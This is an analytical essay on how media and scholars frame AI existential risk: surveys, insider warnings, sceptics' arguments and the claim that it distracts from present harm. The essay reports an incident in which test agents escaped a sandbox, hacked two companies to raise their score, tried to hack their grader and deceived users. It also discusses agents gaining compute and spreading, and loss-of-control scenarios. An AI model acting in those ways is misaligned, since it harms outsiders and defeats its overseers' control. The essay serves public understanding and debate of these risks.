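Writers can get very different stories from the 2023 survey without misquoting it. The proposed treaty cites the 38%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half the respondents gave 5% or more. An optimist could cite the 68% who thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Headlines about extinction also leave out the second half of the question, which covers disempowerment. A researcher who expects people to live comfortably under machines they can't overrule might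 answer 30% for disempowerment and almost nothing for extinction.

Coverage also loses distinctions between proposed remedies. The summary of *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour "slowing or stopping" frontier development. That figure combines researchers who agree with Amodei and those who agree with Yudkowsky.

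The wording of the questions also affects the numbers. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. On timing, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of every occupation at 2116. A gap of 69 years between such similar questions is a reason to be wary of quoting either date.

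Only about 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part. If people who fear AI were more willing to answer, the results would be too high. Such self-selection was extreme at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, where the audience answered a version of the same question and gave an average of 50.5%. To reduce this bias, Grace and colleagues revealed little about the questions before people agreed to take part, which the Harvard organisers could not do. They also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Both make a large bias less likely, but they couldn't compare the opinions of people who answered with those of people who didn't.

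Critics in *Scientific American* also objected that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea, and pointed to the survey organisation's links with effective altruism. A University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers took a different approach and led to a different headline. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (October 2025), Karanam answered that the survey "suggests not". Both surveys could be right, since someone can put extinction at 5% when asked for a number and still worry more about something else.

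The best objection to the surveys is that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on civilisation. Supporters of caution can reply that they don't need an accurate forecast, because if a large share of the people who know the technology can't rule out a disaster, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to go ahead. This reply works even if the true chance of disaster is 2%, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a ban and a short delay.

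A survey of national security specialists, whom one might expect to favour a race with China, addresses the trade-off more directly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of them put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. But a catastrophe need not be existential, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, supported the survey.

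### What insiders know

After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, reporters relied heavily on testimony from people inside the companies. Perrigo's *TIME* article *The AI Tipping Point* (2026) describes the industry's "growing alarm" and the struggle to turn warnings into action. It starts from the danger and focuses on the response.

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within the next decade was the most quoted. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left the decade out of its headline and combined "chance" with "could", so readers can't tell whether the figure is the chance that AI will kill all humans or the chance that this is possible. Common Dreams included Hubinger's more important remark that "the risk from present models is low", since his forecast was about future systems.

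Other headlines replaced one kind of disaster with another. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, referred to extinction, but the article quoted Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Permanent loss of control is an existential risk, but people could survive it. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, attributed the idea that AI could "exterminate humanity within the decade" to people in the industry. The headline's "some researchers" was a more careful attribution.

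The agreement between insiders is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Hinton and Hubinger gave similar numbers. But *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports much the same answer from 241 language models, made by 33 developers, that were given the 2023 survey question. The models have no inside knowledge and probably learned the figure from what people write, and some of those people may have picked it up from each other too.

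A sceptic can fairly object that sincerely believing something isn't evidence that it's true, and that people who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. But insiders also know things outsiders don't. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was much stronger evidence than his 10% estimate, and would have made a better headline, because it described work he leads and reporters could ask Anthropic to respond to it.

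### From a hacked start-up to the end of humanity

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios, they reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, trying to get a better score. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training. Amodei added that the agents had tried to hack the program grading them and had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He acknowledged that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

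ABC7 Los Angeles linked to a headline saying that "Skynet Day" had come too close to science fiction. Skynet is the AI in the *Terminator* films that starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. The comparison leaves out that OpenAI's agents were trying to do well in a hacking test, so readers may imagine that the agents rebelled against their makers.

Common Dreams moved in a single sentence from reports of agents escaping control and deceiving users to researchers' warnings about AI that surpasses human abilities. This skipped several steps between the incidents and a catastrophe. Future agents would have to keep the same faults while becoming far more capable, and they would have to avoid detection or resist attempts to shut them down. Their goals would also have to lead them to kill people or permanently exclude them from power. The July incident is good evidence that agents can break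 out of a test and harm outsiders in pursuit of a goal, but weak evidence for the later steps, since people discovered the attack and regained control.

Some writers have tried to fill the gap with scenarios that are more specific than "Skynet" but stop well short of extinction. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks.

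The strongest reason to doubt the inference is that engineers could treat the incident as an ordinary security failure and build a better test environment. Amodei would answer that a better test environment doesn't correct whatever made the agents attack strangers for a test score, and that similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. His argument is more convincing on pacing, because a company that can't yet predict what its agents will do has a good reason to wait before making them stronger, whether or not they could ever kill everyone.

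### How fast is progress speeding up?

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration was due to AI, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

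Lifland and colleagues converted this into AI making progress 1.7 times as fast. That figure is consistent with a simple calculation, since 2 raised to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7. Using 1.3 and 3 in place of 2 gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4.

Newsletter writers then drew much larger conclusions. Lifland and colleagues' headline continued "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", though the post warned of possible modelling errors and assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a "naive extrapolation" implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded. Cotra works at METR but stressed that the opinions were her own. By 19 November, Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, was telling readers that METR attributed "almost all" of the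 acceleration to AI. This omitted METR's "perhaps" and the fifth of the effect that METR had not attributed to AI.

Readers also needed to know that METR had studied one company and that Anthropic had redacted important evidence from the public version. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the estimate.

One doubling in speed doesn't mean that more will follow. Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* made a sceptical case against runaway self-improvement in September, before METR's report. Linch notes that AI assistance doesn't give a company more chips, and that research gets harder once people have found the easy ideas. He argues from these limits that AI must be speeding up the research work by far more than double, but they could also stop the acceleration from compounding. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,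 however, METR had found no sign yet of a bottleneck or of strongly diminishing returns.

Even very fast progress would be dangerous only if safety research fell behind. AI could speed up safety research too, and METR's estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving doesn't show whether capabilities or safety will advance faster. Five days after METR's report, Conitzer (2026) argued in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about where self-improvement is likely to lead. That is a reason to be careful about starting it and to distrust anyone who predicts the year of the outcome.

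## How do outlets argue that the fear is overblown?

Sceptics make four separate arguments against the fear of extinction, and columnists often combine them without distinguishing them. They say that today's AI lacks the kind of intelligence that the danger requires, that nobody has explained how a capable machine would kill everyone, that people in the industry are bad at predicting the future, and that the whole story comes from religion and science fiction. A better model can refute the first argument within months but has little effect on the other three.

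### What Marcus accepts

Sceptics also differ in how much danger they think AI poses. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, thinks it poses a lot. Two days after Coxon's resignation thread, he told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper not to worry about human extinction, though the full headline of his article, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), adds "by 2030".

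Marcus thinks that AI already does harm, that it carries many real risks and that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day. He defended Coxon against lies about his career and agreed with him that the companies were guilty of hubris. He also suggested that helping the two companies to grow might be among "the worst things humanity has ever done". But he rejects the claim that machines will soon try to take over and will succeed in killing everyone. A year earlier he had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for *The Times Literary Supplement*, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* he condensed his advice to "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

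Anyone who read only the 2026 headline could think Marcus believes AI is safe. The headline is also a better reply to Coxon's warning than to Hubinger's, which covers the period to 2036. Since Marcus expects superintelligence eventually, he and Hubinger disagree about how soon it will come and how deadly it will be. A supporter of caution could accept "not by 2030" and still think there is little time to prepare.

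### Is today's AI the wrong kind of machine?

Cal Newport (2026) argued more bluntly on the same day, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI, or whether it is possible. Anthropic and OpenAI build large language models, which learn by predicting text, and Newport thinks making these models bigger won't be nearly enough. The companies expect AI to work out the missing steps by improving itself, an idea he said futurists had been peddling since the 1960s. He predicted "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but still wanted someone to intervene against the companies.

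Newport may well be right about size, but the companies don't rely on size alone. They also train models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and let them use tools and work in teams. His dismissal of self-improvement as an old trope is no longer adequate, because two months later METR estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, mostly due to AI, which made self-improvement something that can be measured.

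Slightly older claims have held up less well. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) described current models as narrow and found no sign of self-improvement. In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that bar exams overstate language models' abilities because they test what such models do well, "retrieving and applying memorized information". They also thought AI's effect on real software engineering looked modest.

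By late 2026, AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had settled several famous open problems in mathematics. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*. Claude could not have memorised the proof, because none existed before, so columnists can no longer accurately say that these systems only repeat what people have written.

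Sceptics can still make a narrower argument, that success in mathematics may not carry over to war or politics. A computer can check every line of a proof, so a model can fail thousands of times with little consequence until it succeeds. Nobody can check a plan for winning a war or running a country that way. Bareis and colleagues warn against inferring general ability from success at games and tests, and the warning applies to theorems too. But sceptics who now place AI's limits in politics instead of mathematics should do so tentatively. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, wrote that anyone with a fixed list of what AI will do "is reasoning from a bad premise".

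### "AI as Normal Technology"

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But their main argument is that technologies change the world only when people build products from them, adopt the products and reorganise their work, which takes decades. Electric dynamos did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around them.

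Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to catastrophe. They argue that intelligence matters less than power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people can limit how much power they give a machine. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns all the world's resources into them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

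One fear is that a smarter AI might behave well only until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have shown some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem" that developers can tackle with tests, monitoring and other AI systems. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that their thesis should hold even if AI improves itself, because benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.

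OpenAI's July 2026 incident casts some doubt on that last claim. The company was still testing its agents when they attacked other firms' computers, which nobody had given them access to. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI had neglected precautions they recommend, such as giving a system only the access it needs, and that people regained control. But the example of the robot in the shop is reassuring only if dangerous systems reveal their faults early, on small tasks, which supporters of caution doubt.

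Journalists rarely mention that the essay also leaves out military AI and describes only what it considers the *median* outcome, the middle of the range of possible futures. Someone could agree that AI will most likely spread as slowly as electricity did and still give catastrophe a 10% chance.

The press welcomed the essay as a way out of a tiresome debate. In *MIT Technology Review*, O'Donnell presented it as a third option between utopia and dystopia, and the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* discussed it with Narayanan, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) records. The economist Batabyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found it "refreshing" to see AI treated as "just another, albeit powerful, technology". A writer in *Prospect* was deeply sympathetic but worried about the word "normal".

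That worry was justified. Narayanan and Kapoor had to explain that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. When some readers came to agree with them after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed, they told those readers that they might have misunderstood the thesis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in November a research organisation to study, among other things, the prospects of self-improvement, and wrote that adapting to advanced AI would take "dramatic institutional change". An editor who uses their work to tell readers that nothing much will happen has misread it.

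Critics think the essay answers the wrong question. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thought Narayanan and Kapoor were probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but asked whether AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. Slow adoption by offices and hospitals would reassure people worried about jobs more than those worried about what happens inside AI laboratories.

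### How would a machine kill everyone?

Marcus argued that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not be unplugged, somebody would still have to explain how they would wipe out the whole human species. He had never seen a sophisticated explanation, and he found even the best one he knew, in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, weak. He thought people who fear extinction underrate humanity and know nothing about how war works.

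Other reviewers also thought the book left gaps. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained that it did not fully explain some of its premises, and Kraus (2025) titled his review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. A CNN interview drew similar criticism. CNN asked Coxon for a scenario that could end in extinction, and he pointed to the July hacking incident. The science writer Philip Ball thought the interviewer should have replied, "That's all you've got?" In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) said he could have made up the story himself, without inside knowledge.

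This argument still holds after the mathematical results of 2026, and it is strongest against the claim that AI would kill everyone. A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive, scattered across every continent. An AI that killed the people who run power stations and chip factories would soon stop working, unless it had already built machines to replace them.

People who fear extinction usually answer demands for a detailed scenario with an analogy to chess. A beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will lead to the defeat. That is a good reason not to demand a detailed scenario, but chess players start with equal pieces and nothing on the board is hidden. Outside chess, the cleverer side often loses. If the analogy were enough to settle the matter, its supporters would never have to give evidence.

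A more convincing reply is that extinction isn't the only existential outcome. AI systems that permanently controlled money, weapons and communications could leave everyone alive but powerless, and Marcus's question about annihilation doesn't cover that possibility.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left its agents a route to the internet. Ball adds that staff could have switched the system off at any time, "had they been paying attention". These points are a good answer to journalists who wrote that the AI had "gone rogue", but they offer less reassurance, because the staff were not paying attention.

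### How good are insiders at prediction?

AI workers are no gurus and have got most of their predictions wrong, according to the subheading of Ball's article. Sceptics can point to Hinton, who said around 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital that uses more than 250 AI models, has since hired 55% more radiologists, according to *Prospect*, and Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025), in *The Guardian*, notes that Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Ball also mocks optimists such as Hassabis, who forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so.

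Justifying "most" would take a count, though, not just a few notorious failures. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the superintelligence scenario *AI 2027*, published predictions for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject his worldview, called his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but said those about its social effects were mostly wrong about the direction of change. Perhaps insiders are better at predicting what machines will do than how society will respond. A forecast of extinction requires both, so this supports some of Marcus's doubt. But sceptics who rely on their own sense of what AI can't do also have a poor recent record. And Shariatmadari added that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

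The complaint about expertise is strongest against the proposed remedies. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* attacked Yudkowsky and Soares for suggesting that nuclear powers should threaten to strike countries that pursue forbidden AI research, which the reviewer thought might start a war that would wipe out humanity. The reviewer wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares often admit they are outside their field and then make confident recommendations anyway, though Marcus, Newport and Ball are not experts on war either.

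Ball also objected that Hubinger's 10% seemed arbitrary. Narayanan and Kapoor had explained the problem more carefully in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, so their numbers are personal judgements and can differ by orders of magnitude.

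They compare catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. Research might likewise show that the danger from misaligned AI is zero. A supporter of caution can accept the comparison, since the astronomers took 2% seriously enough to keep measuring. If nobody has grounds to put the risk at 10%, the same is true of zero, so Marcus's reassurance is as much a personal judgement as Hubinger's alarm.

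### What did academic papers assume?

Bareis and colleagues examined how scholars construct such forecasts. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals for work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 items and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject. At least two of the three reviewers read each one.

Many papers calculated probabilities and dates, and Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers make speculation look objective and turn authors into "experts". One paper concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Many authors assumed that AI would become conscious or self-aware, without showing how. Almost none discussed the chips, money, energy and politics on which AI depends. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that rapid self-improvement would run into physical limits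 and diminishing returns. Bareis and colleagues concluded that the scenarios were closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

The review is good evidence that much of the academic literature is careless, but weaker evidence that the danger is unreal. A paper that omits chip factories may be incomplete without being wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only a machine that pursues the wrong goal effectively, not a conscious one. Bareis and colleagues also limited themselves to peer-reviewed papers, which excluded the books and blogs where, as they acknowledge, much of the debate takes place.

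### Religion and science fiction

The most quoted insult in this debate came from Stephen Marche, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for *The New York Times*. His review also covered two other books about AI and was headlined "A.I. Bots or Us: Who Will End Humanity First?" (Simanaitis, 2025, *A.I. Primers*). Marche compared Yudkowsky and Soares's book to a Scientology manual and, according to the encyclopedia entry *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said that reading it was like being trapped in a room with irritating students on their first mushroom trip. *The Spectator* called the book "third-rate sci-fi", and Newport accused the AI companies of trying to summon "an AI messiah". O'Sullivan (2025) wrote about technology "prophets" and a God-like machine in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*.

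Marche's comparison describes how the book felt to read, but a tedious book can be correct. As The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* put it, when a book claims that everyone is going to die, "the only question that matters" is whether that is true.

Ball made a more serious version of the case in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect*. He wrote that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He argued that centuries of stories about intelligent machines had prepared audiences to believe the industry, and that politicians and journalists had few ways to question technologists. The presenter Victoria Derbyshire could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." when Hinton defended Hubinger's estimate on *Newsnight*.

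This helps to explain why the warnings spread and why interviewers asked so few follow-up questions, but it can't show that the warnings are false. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which the physicist Leo Szilard read before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that made them possible. Ball also sets the probabilities aside, which gives a reader who puts the risk at 10% no reason to lower that estimate.

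Some people who fear AI accept part of the criticism. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Bareis and colleagues found an "almost messianic confidence" in some of the papers they read. Such confidence is a good reason to distrust a writer's dates and percentages and to look for a calmer writer who makes the same argument.

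Comparisons with past prophets can also backfire. Robbins (2026) recalled in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* that Wulfstan, the Archbishop of York, told the English in 1014 that the world was nearing its end. The world did not end, but by then a Viking army had burned Oxford and the king had fled to Normandy, so Wulfstan's listeners had good reason to be afraid.

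## How do outlets argue that existential risk distracts from present harm?

Many writers argue that talk of extinction does damage even if the danger is real, without discussing whether AI could kill everyone. They say that readers, editors and lawmakers have limited attention, so focusing on extinction leaves less for the people whom AI is already hurting. They add that the companies causing this harm benefit when attention shifts to extinction.

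Columnists tend to combine these two complaints, but they need different evidence. The claim that existential risk crowds out present harm is causal, and data on news coverage, budgets or laws could show whether it is true. Crowding out could happen by accident, even if every company head were sincere. The claim that companies gain from the diversion depends on crowding out, because they can't gain from it if no attention is diverted.

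### From *Nature* to *The Intercept*

The argument that existential risk distracts from present harm predates ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi trace it to a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who wrote of a "blind spot" in AI research. In 2023 it became a standard reply to warnings about extinction. That May, two weeks after Hinton left Google, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute told readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems.

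The following month, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" (Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*) and said that the idea of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. The editorial also complained that doomsday stories push countries into an AI race, including a military one, and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*).

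Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, made the same argument in the press. *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, a *Scientific American* opinion piece by Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, asked for policy that keeps the focus on not using AI to hurt people. Bender told CNN that if "imaginary science fiction scenarios" occupied the public and regulators, companies might get away with "data theft and exploitative practices for longer". She was still making this point to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists also blamed the journalists who invite predictions of catastrophe.

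Some executives have also used the argument. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then at Meta, who said that current problems deserved full attention, and Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, who contrasted "doomsday scenarios" with immediate risks. A company that fears rules on its future models has its own reasons to call concern about them a distraction, so the argument doesn't always work against the industry.

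On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay on pacing, *The Intercept* published Lennard's (2026) column *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Lennard argued that, whether or not tech executives believed their own warnings, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She also found the timing suspicious, because the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

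The point about sincerity is good because it lets Lennard avoid an argument about motives that nobody can settle. The point about timing is weak because opposition to data centres had been growing for months, so a warning at almost any time in 2026 would have looked suspicious. This one also began with an employee who resigned in protest. Lennard also noted that AI shares had fallen during the "latest doom cycle", which counts against the idea that the warning was a diversion meant to protect the industry.

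### Jobs, bills and borrowed money

Writers contrast extinction with a range of present harms. Lennard's column is about data centres and the use of AI in war. Bender's complaint to the BBC was about environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), by Branko Marcetic, covers health care, education and war, where people use AI that is not ready for the job. The technology journalist Brian Merchant listed mass surveillance and software that companies buy to replace staff. An author interviewed by Salon (2026) called AI the biggest technology bubble ever and argued that its promoters sustain the bubble by promising to replace labour.

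The evidence on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported in 2025, from American payroll records, that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Pay had changed much less. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark two years after the release of ChatGPT. Neither study covers the far more capable systems of 2026.

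Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the trade publication Enlit World. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that their use would reach about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Whether households pay for this depends on where they live. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern American states and Washington, D.C., estimated that data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for the year from June 2025. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found that between 2019 and 2024, states where demand grew fastest tended to have smaller price rises, because utilities could spread the grid's fixed costs over more sales. Demand pushes bills up when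 supply can't keep pace, as in much of PJM's territory.

The newest worry is about borrowing to fund AI. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to the Reuters report *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Investors were already nervous. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

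These concerns are serious, and job losses and higher bills matter to people regardless of any theory of superintelligence. But not all of them are present harms. A crash caused by AI debt is a forecast, as extinction is, though crashes are much more familiar. The two forecasts also rest on different expectations about the technology. The Bank fears that AI will generate too little revenue to repay lenders, while people who fear extinction expect AI to become too powerful. Both could happen, since the dot-com crash of 2000 ruined many investors without stopping the internet. But a writer who cites the bubble as evidence that AI is weak can't easily cite mass unemployment as well.

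### Does anyone have to choose?

Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *TIME* two months after the *Nature* editorial, countered that people can worry about both existential risk and present harm. Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, went further and accused *Nature*'s editors of recklessness.

Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but its engineers thought the risk was nearer one in 100. For AI that might endanger humanity, Price suggests a much stricter standard from commercial aviation,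 a risk of no more than about one in ten million. By that standard, *Nature*'s editors would have needed overwhelming evidence to dismiss the danger, and Price sees no sign that they had it.

Price's rule is a good reply to anyone who says that extinction deserves no attention, but it doesn't settle how much attention extinction deserves, which is what the distraction argument is about. An editor could accept the rule and still assign one reporter to existential risk and ten to hospitals, schools and employers.

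Some people who warn of extinction have openly ranked it above present harms. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who, when asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, replied that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that being replaced by digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Neither man called for less work on bias, but AI ethics researchers who hear their subject dismissed in this way have some reason to expect that it will lose money and attention.

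### What did Hoes and Gilardi test?

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published the best-known test of the distraction argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, recruited through the survey platform Prolific and balanced by sex and political ideology. Nobody could take part twice. The first experiment, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

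Participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, five about its immediate risks, or five about its benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they occurred. If the distraction argument is right, people who have just read about extinction should give lower ratings to immediate harm. Hoes and Gilardi registered that prediction in advance, along with 68 others. With so many predictions, a few will seem to come true by luck, so they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an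 effect at least that large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
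| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

As might be expected, the headlines about extinction made AI seem somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are also positive, though only one is clearly more than chance. If anything, reading them made AI look more dangerous in general.

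The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Hoes and Gilardi's second study, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their third study, which was larger and had participants rate every statement in each category instead of one picked at random, found a small rise. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect in that study probably lay between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. Averaging the two studies, weighted by number of participants, gives a fall of about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, which is too small to suggest much distraction.

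Participants rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones but, oddly, expected both to have roughly the same impact. Few people who took the end of humanity literally would give it the same impact score as biased software. Many participants were probably recording how worried they felt, in which case the impact scores are weak evidence of how they would weigh the two kinds of risk.

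### Why can't a survey settle it?

Participants who rate each risk separately don't have to choose between them. They can give extinction an eight and job losses a nine, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks and to sign a petition, and in the second study asked about support for AI policies, but their short article concentrates on the ratings.

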